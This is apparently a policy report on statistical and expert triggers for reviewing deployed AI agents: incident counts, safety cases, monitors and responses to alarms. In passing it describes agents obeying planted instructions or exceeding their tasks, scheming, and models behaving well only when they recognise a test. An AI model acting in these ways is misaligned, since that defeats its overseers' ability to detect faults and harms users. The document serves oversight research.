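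Records of real incidents suggest that missing rules are not the usual problem. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents involving AI agents by root cause. In 82 (41 per cent), the agent obeyed an untrusted instruction, such as text that an attacker had planted. In 27 the agent went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong target, such as a file path or recipient. Almost any sensible specification would already forbid most of these acts. A world model could easily leave out some of the hazards, because they were ordinary features of the agent's surroundings, such as a long inbox or an amount in the wrong unit. Two people assigned the causes from summaries, and one of the paper's authors checked 30 at random and agreed with all 30. By the rule of three, up to 10 per cent of the labels could still be wrong.

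Sorting incidents takes judgement as well as good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates the agent's own errors from flaws in its design and from features of its surroundings, such as the tools it could use, but notes that these can overlap. For example, if an agent pursues a badly chosen reward, a developer could redesign the reward or describe the task better. Developers will also usually prefer to file an incident under agreed risk, so someone else should make that decision.

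### One dull event can refute a world model

Suppose the world model gives the agent no chance of reaching the backup server, and one night the agent writes an empty file there. Nobody loses anything, and no journalist would report it. By Bayes' rule,

P(model | event) = P(event | model) × P(model) ÷ P(event).

The first factor on the right is zero, so the probability that the model is correct is also zero, however confident the engineers were. Any proof that assumed the agent could not reach the backups no longer protects anybody. If the agent instead destroys a couple's only wedding photographs and the story makes headlines worldwide, the model may still be correct, because it allowed for such losses.

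Realistic models rarely give an event a probability of exactly zero, so the parties would have to list the excluded events in advance and agree on a ceiling for their combined probability. A separate ceiling for each event would not work. If the list had 10,000 events, each with a one in a billion chance per task, a correct model would produce about ten of them in every million tasks. If the ceiling of one in a billion covers the whole list, the chance of any such event in a million tasks is at most one in 1,000.

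Somebody also has to verify the event, because logs can be wrong. Suppose the log falsely records an excluded event once in a million tasks. Even if the model is correct and real events occur at its ceiling of one in a billion tasks, the log would contain about 1,000 false records for every real event.

Engineers can automate part of the trigger rule. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes monitors that compare a machine's behaviour with the mathematical model used in its safety proof. If the two differ, the monitor overrides the controller and switches to a safe fallback. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes something similar for AI systems, with a trustworthy backup for cases such as a moving car, where switching the controller off would be dangerous. A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, so the parties should also accept reports from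 users and outside researchers.

Nobody has a complete world model for general-purpose AI, but developers make narrower claims that a single event can refute, for example that a model cannot leave its container. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was a response to such an event.

### Counting the harms that the specification permits

Harms that the specification permits still need to be counted. The rule here is an illustration made for this report, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. It tests the agreed rate of one serious harm per million tasks against a rate of three per million, using the same alarm line of 2.77 as the heart transplant example.

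A harm is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the running total. The higher rate also predicts two more harms in every million tasks, so each million tasks subtracts 2:

total = 1.10 × harms − 2 × tasks in millions.

One harm brings the total to at most 1.10 and two bring it to at most 2.20, so one or two harms can't set off the alarm, however much publicity they get. Three harms can set it off only if they occur within the first 260,000 tasks. Five harms within the first million tasks always set it off, because the total is then at least 5.49 − 2 = 3.49.

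If the true rate is three per million, the total rises by an average of 3 × 1.10 − 2 = 1.30 per million tasks. Dividing 2.77 by 1.30 gives a wait of about 2.1 million tasks, during which about six harms occur. The exact averages are slightly higher, at about 2.4 million tasks and seven harms, because the total usually overshoots the line. Two or three of those harms would have happened at the agreed rate anyway, so the delay allows about five extra harms. If the true rate stays at one per million, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is about 4 per cent.

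The test detects smaller increases slowly or not at all. Detecting a rise to two per million would take roughly 15 million tasks and 30 harms. At rates below about 1.8 per million, the total tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound even though the agent is breaking the agreed limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that any monitor tuned to one alternative rate has such a blind spot, in which excess harm can keep accumulating. In its experiments, less harm went undetected with a monitor that combined many alternative rates. A combined monitor is probably the better choice for the two-track rule, although its arithmetic is harder to explain to the public.

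Permanent monitoring also needs a floor at zero, as in a cusum chart. With that floor, the rule would detect a rise to three per million a little sooner, but it would give a false alarm about once every 20 million tasks. A popular service might complete that many tasks in a day, but the agreed limit would then permit 20 serious harms a day, so the parties would presumably have chosen a much stricter limit.

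Statistical tests that allow constant checking are well established, but according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied them to the evidence used in AI governance. Engineers have proposed them for individual agents. In *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), for example, an alarm based on such a test can stop an agent or refer it to a person after any step of its work, with a limit set in advance on the chance of a false alarm.

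### Why counting cannot guard against catastrophe

The counting rule can't respond before the third harm. That may be acceptable when the harm is one company's lost files, but it would be absurd if each harm killed 1,000 people. A stricter limit doesn't solve this, because testing one catastrophe per billion tasks against three per billion would still take about seven catastrophes on average, spread over 1,000 times as many tasks. A much wider gap between the two rates would let a single catastrophe trigger the alarm, but too late to prevent that catastrophe.

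Catastrophes therefore need triggers based on precursors and test results. Suppose the agent uses stolen passwords (ones nobody gave it) 1,000 times as often as it destroys data, which at the agreed level means once in 1,000 tasks. The same test would detect a tripling in the use of stolen passwords after about 2,400 tasks and seven such uses. The chance that the agent had destroyed any data by then would be less than 1 per cent.

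*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the same argument for driverless cars. If near misses are much more common than losses, engineers can build confidence faster than losses occur by investigating near misses and correcting their causes. But the calculation assumes that a fixed share of precursors turn into harm. If a new model steals passwords half as often but does ten times as much harm with each one, the precursor count will fall while the danger rises fivefold.

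Some precursors are so serious that a single case should trigger action. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose immediate escalation if a model helps somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a developer loses control of a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They object to this condition because the developer usually can't see what the thief does next.

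For triggers like these, missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows how to set a monitor's threshold so that the chance of missing unsafe output stays below a chosen level. This produces a high rate of false alarms, which is tolerable if each one leads to a short check but not if each one shuts down a service.

### Indicators tied to a safety case

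Safety engineers already use something close to a two-track rule. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds that an indicator should state the exposure it covers, as a length of time or a number of events.

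UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely only on lagging indicators, which reveal a problem after the harm has happened. For the claim that a car reliably notices pedestrians, collisions with pedestrians would be a lagging indicator. Late braking would be a leading indicator, because it can reveal the same problem earlier.

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe three problems with relying on these indicators. A claim can be false even when every indicator looks normal, a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor, and a warning may come too late to act on. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the set of indicators is incomplete. Such a loss would be a good trigger for the immediate track, even if it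 was within the agreed rate, because it reveals a gap in the monitoring.

How one violation changes confidence in a claim matters a great deal. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried a new method on simulated software that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, one more missed cone would lower the estimated detection rate by only about 0.04 percentage points. They designed their method so that confidence instead grows slowly while there are no violations and drops at once when one occurs.

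An immediate drop in confidence is right when the violation should never happen. It is a mistake when the safety case already allows for occasional failures, because confidence would then fall each time an expected failure occurred. The formula itself would overreact to single events. Herd and colleagues reduce this danger by using a threshold for what counts as a violation, so the method's success depends heavily on where engineers set it.

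For general-purpose AI, Lee and colleagues describe safety cases that link claims to live measurements and need fresh evidence as the model changes. They warn that the thresholds now in use are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). It recommends that an AI safety case specify what would trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in capability, and under what conditions its argument no longer applies.

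### How developers' own thresholds score

Developers' safety frameworks use a related if-then rule. It pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model might be, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. For example, if a model completes 60 per cent of a set of expert hacking tasks, the safeguards must block 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. If they can't, the developer stops until they can.

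*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria and found few rules this clear. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for numerical risk thresholds, and none scored above 10 per cent for numerical standards for safeguards against misuse. Most relied instead on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's framework was a partial exception. It set a threshold for AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

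Promises to stop were also weak. No developer scored above 50 per cent for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which does not commit it to doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to take competitors' practices into account, so one company's lower standards could justify another's.

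These scores measure developers' documents, not their behaviour. They depend on the graders' judgement and on a benchmark drawn partly from older industries such as nuclear power. Several developers have also revised their frameworks since. But anybody can check whether a framework contains a number, and without one an outsider can't tell whether a trigger has fired.

### Lists of incidents and panels of experts

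Laws and proposals for reporting incidents mostly define kinds of event in advance. Gomez and colleagues tested a list of eight criteria on ten cases and concluded that five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. Their scheme groups incidents with the same root cause, which is important in cases like that of the chatbot Grok. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people an hour. Few of those images would count as a severe incident alone, but together they did a lot of harm.

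Gomez and colleagues also recognise that some harms, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health, have no clear beginning or end. A rule triggered by any such harm would fire every day, so they propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. The counting track is based on this principle.

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to cover serious risks, so the results can't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms over ordinary incidents. The criteria also left a lot to judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm both counted as severe enough to escalate, although neither reached the required level in any single category on the numerical scale.

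Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require developers to write a safety case about threats to national security before releasing an advanced system, and to report any event that weakens one of its claims. This rule needs no list of reportable events, so it covers near misses and hazards that a list might omit. But almost any failure weakens some claim slightly, so officials could receive thousands of trivial reports. A threshold for how much a claim must weaken would help, and safety performance indicators could supply one.

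Abraham and colleagues would have panels of experts decide which of six phases each type of incident is in, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". Each phase would have matching measures, such as early-warning monitoring at the start and mandatory reporting or audits if the harm spreads.

### Automatic triggers or expert judgement?

The case for expert panels is strongest where the data are bad. Abraham and colleagues' news-based data on driverless cars had an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report, so a trigger based on those counts could fire months late. Experts can also notice an innocent explanation, such as the nursing homes that made some British doctors' death rates look suspicious.

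But experts can be slow, and they can be wrong in ways that nobody can check. The American aviation regulator had an alarming forecast about the 737 MAX for three months and let the aircraft keep flying. People can also give a declaration more authority than its evidence supports. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post, and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

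The main advantage of an automatic trigger is that the parties commit to it before they know whom it will hurt. It doesn't have to determine the final outcome, and it probably shouldn't, because many of its alarms could be false. Suppose that one monitored system in 100 has a true harm rate of three per million, and the rest have a rate of one per million. The counting rule would eventually flag the bad system and about 4 per cent of the good ones, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. If one system in ten were bad, fewer than three in ten alarms would be false.

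It therefore seems best to start a review automatically when the statistics cross a set threshold, and to let people decide whether to change the specification. Experts should also be able to start a review themselves, since no list will include every hazard, but they should not be able to block one that the rule requires. If they think it is a false alarm, they can close the review quickly and publish their reasons.

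### What happens after an alarm

The response should depend on the evidence and on what a delay could cost. UL 4600's indicators work this way. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses, from slowing the cars down or keeping them out of certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. For the computer-maintenance agent, the parties might agree on something like this:

| Evidence | Immediate response | How the response ends |
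|---|---|---|
| The running total reaches 2.77 | An independent review, while the agent keeps working | The reviewers publish their findings |
| The running total reaches 5.1 | A person must approve the types of task that caused the harm | It lapses after 90 days unless the reviewers renew it |
| A verified event that the world model excludes | The agent loses access to the systems affected | The developer corrects the model and verifies the agent again |
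| A precursor to catastrophe, or a failed critical test | The developer stops the affected use | Independent evaluators accept new evidence of safety |

The higher line of 5.1 makes false restrictions about ten times rarer than false reviews. But if the harm rate has tripled, reaching that line takes about 1.8 million more tasks than reaching the review line, and five or six more harms occur in the meantime. The review starts earlier to avoid this delay.

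*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses a similar structure in a computer simulation of AI regulation. The regulator has three thresholds for the rate of incidents, each with a stronger response than the last. It must wait before repeating most measures, unless a critical incident occurs. All the reported runs used the same thresholds, so they don't show which thresholds work best.

A temporary restriction should expire if the main risk is an overreaction that nobody gets round to reversing. That default would be dangerous where a mistake could be catastrophic, because a developer could simply wait. In such cases it is better for the permission to expire. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a system could run for a fixed period and then shut down, or move to a safe mode, unless somebody verifies it again. The paper gives a simple reason for short periods. If the world model has at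 most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that the system is safe for n steps gives a real probability of safety of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, that is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million.

The debate over crisis laws in finance suggests that a well-organised industry can use an expiry date to escape a good rule. One safeguard is to start the 90 days only after the developer hands over the complete logs. A company would then gain nothing by withholding evidence the way Cruise did when it left out the worst part of an accident.

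Somebody other than the developer must also confirm the facts. Ortega proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could contain the damage, examine the system and its documentation, and require every relevant developer to make improvements. This would spread lessons quickly, but the same agency would find the cause and write the remedy. It would be better to separate those jobs, as American aviation does, and let the investigators also decide which part of the safety argument failed.

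Investigators should use reports from people as well as automatic alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A credible outside report could justify a restriction of a few days while investigators check the logs.

### When the counts mislead

Under-reporting could keep the counting track from triggering. If the true rate is three harms per million tasks but developers report only half of them, the recorded rate would be 1.5 per million, and the test would have only about a one-in-three chance of ever raising an alarm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that two public databases of AI incidents relied on voluntary reports and offered no incentive to make them. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents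 in one database.

Mandatory reporting would help, and regulators can estimate what is still missing by comparing independent sources. Suppose monitoring software finds 20 harms, users report 15, and five are on both lists. The software has found a third of the harms that users reported. If it finds the same share of all harms, the true total is about 60, and the two sources together have found only 30. This method fails if both sources tend to miss the same harms, such as those whose victims never learn that an AI system was involved.

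A developer could also game the count. Adding two million trivial tasks subtracts 4 from the total, enough to cancel more than three serious harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns more generally that a proxy for harm can stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it. To make gaming harder, the parties should define a task before monitoring starts and keep separate counts for routine and risky work. They also need to decide what counts as one harm. If a software fault destroys five customers' data in an hour, counting five harms sets off the alarm even though the harms are not independent. Counting the fault once keeps the test valid, but the review should consider the size of the damage separately.

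Sometimes nobody knows the exposure. If five harms have occurred in between one million and three million tasks, the final total could be as high as 3.49, which is above the alarm line, or as low as −0.51. A developer that runs its own service can count tasks and report them confidentially, but nobody can count them for a model that people download and run themselves. For such a model the counting track won't work, and the parties have to rely on expert panels, tests before release and events that refute a safety claim.

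Models may also change faster than the data accumulate. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks a month would need about 20 years to reach 2.4 million. Statisticians can test a sequence of changing models instead of a fixed one, as *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) demonstrates for models that keep adapting after release. A regulator could therefore keep one running count for the service across all its versions. The pooled count would help show whether the service has been safe, but it would be weak evidence about a newly released version. Each major update should therefore trigger new tests and restart the precursor counts.

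The hardest objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that ordinary testing can't easily rule this out. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them and always behaves well in those. By the rule of three, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test could be as high as 3 per cent, instead of the 0.3 per cent that the results seem to support. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on that rate.

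A failed test is still strong evidence, because a model that hides its faults would produce false passes rather than false failures. The rule should therefore allow a restriction after a failed test, but require more than a passed test to lift it. Evaluators could ask for tests that closely resemble real work, evidence from the model's internals about whether it recognised that it was being tested, or safeguards that would work even if the model tried to get round them.
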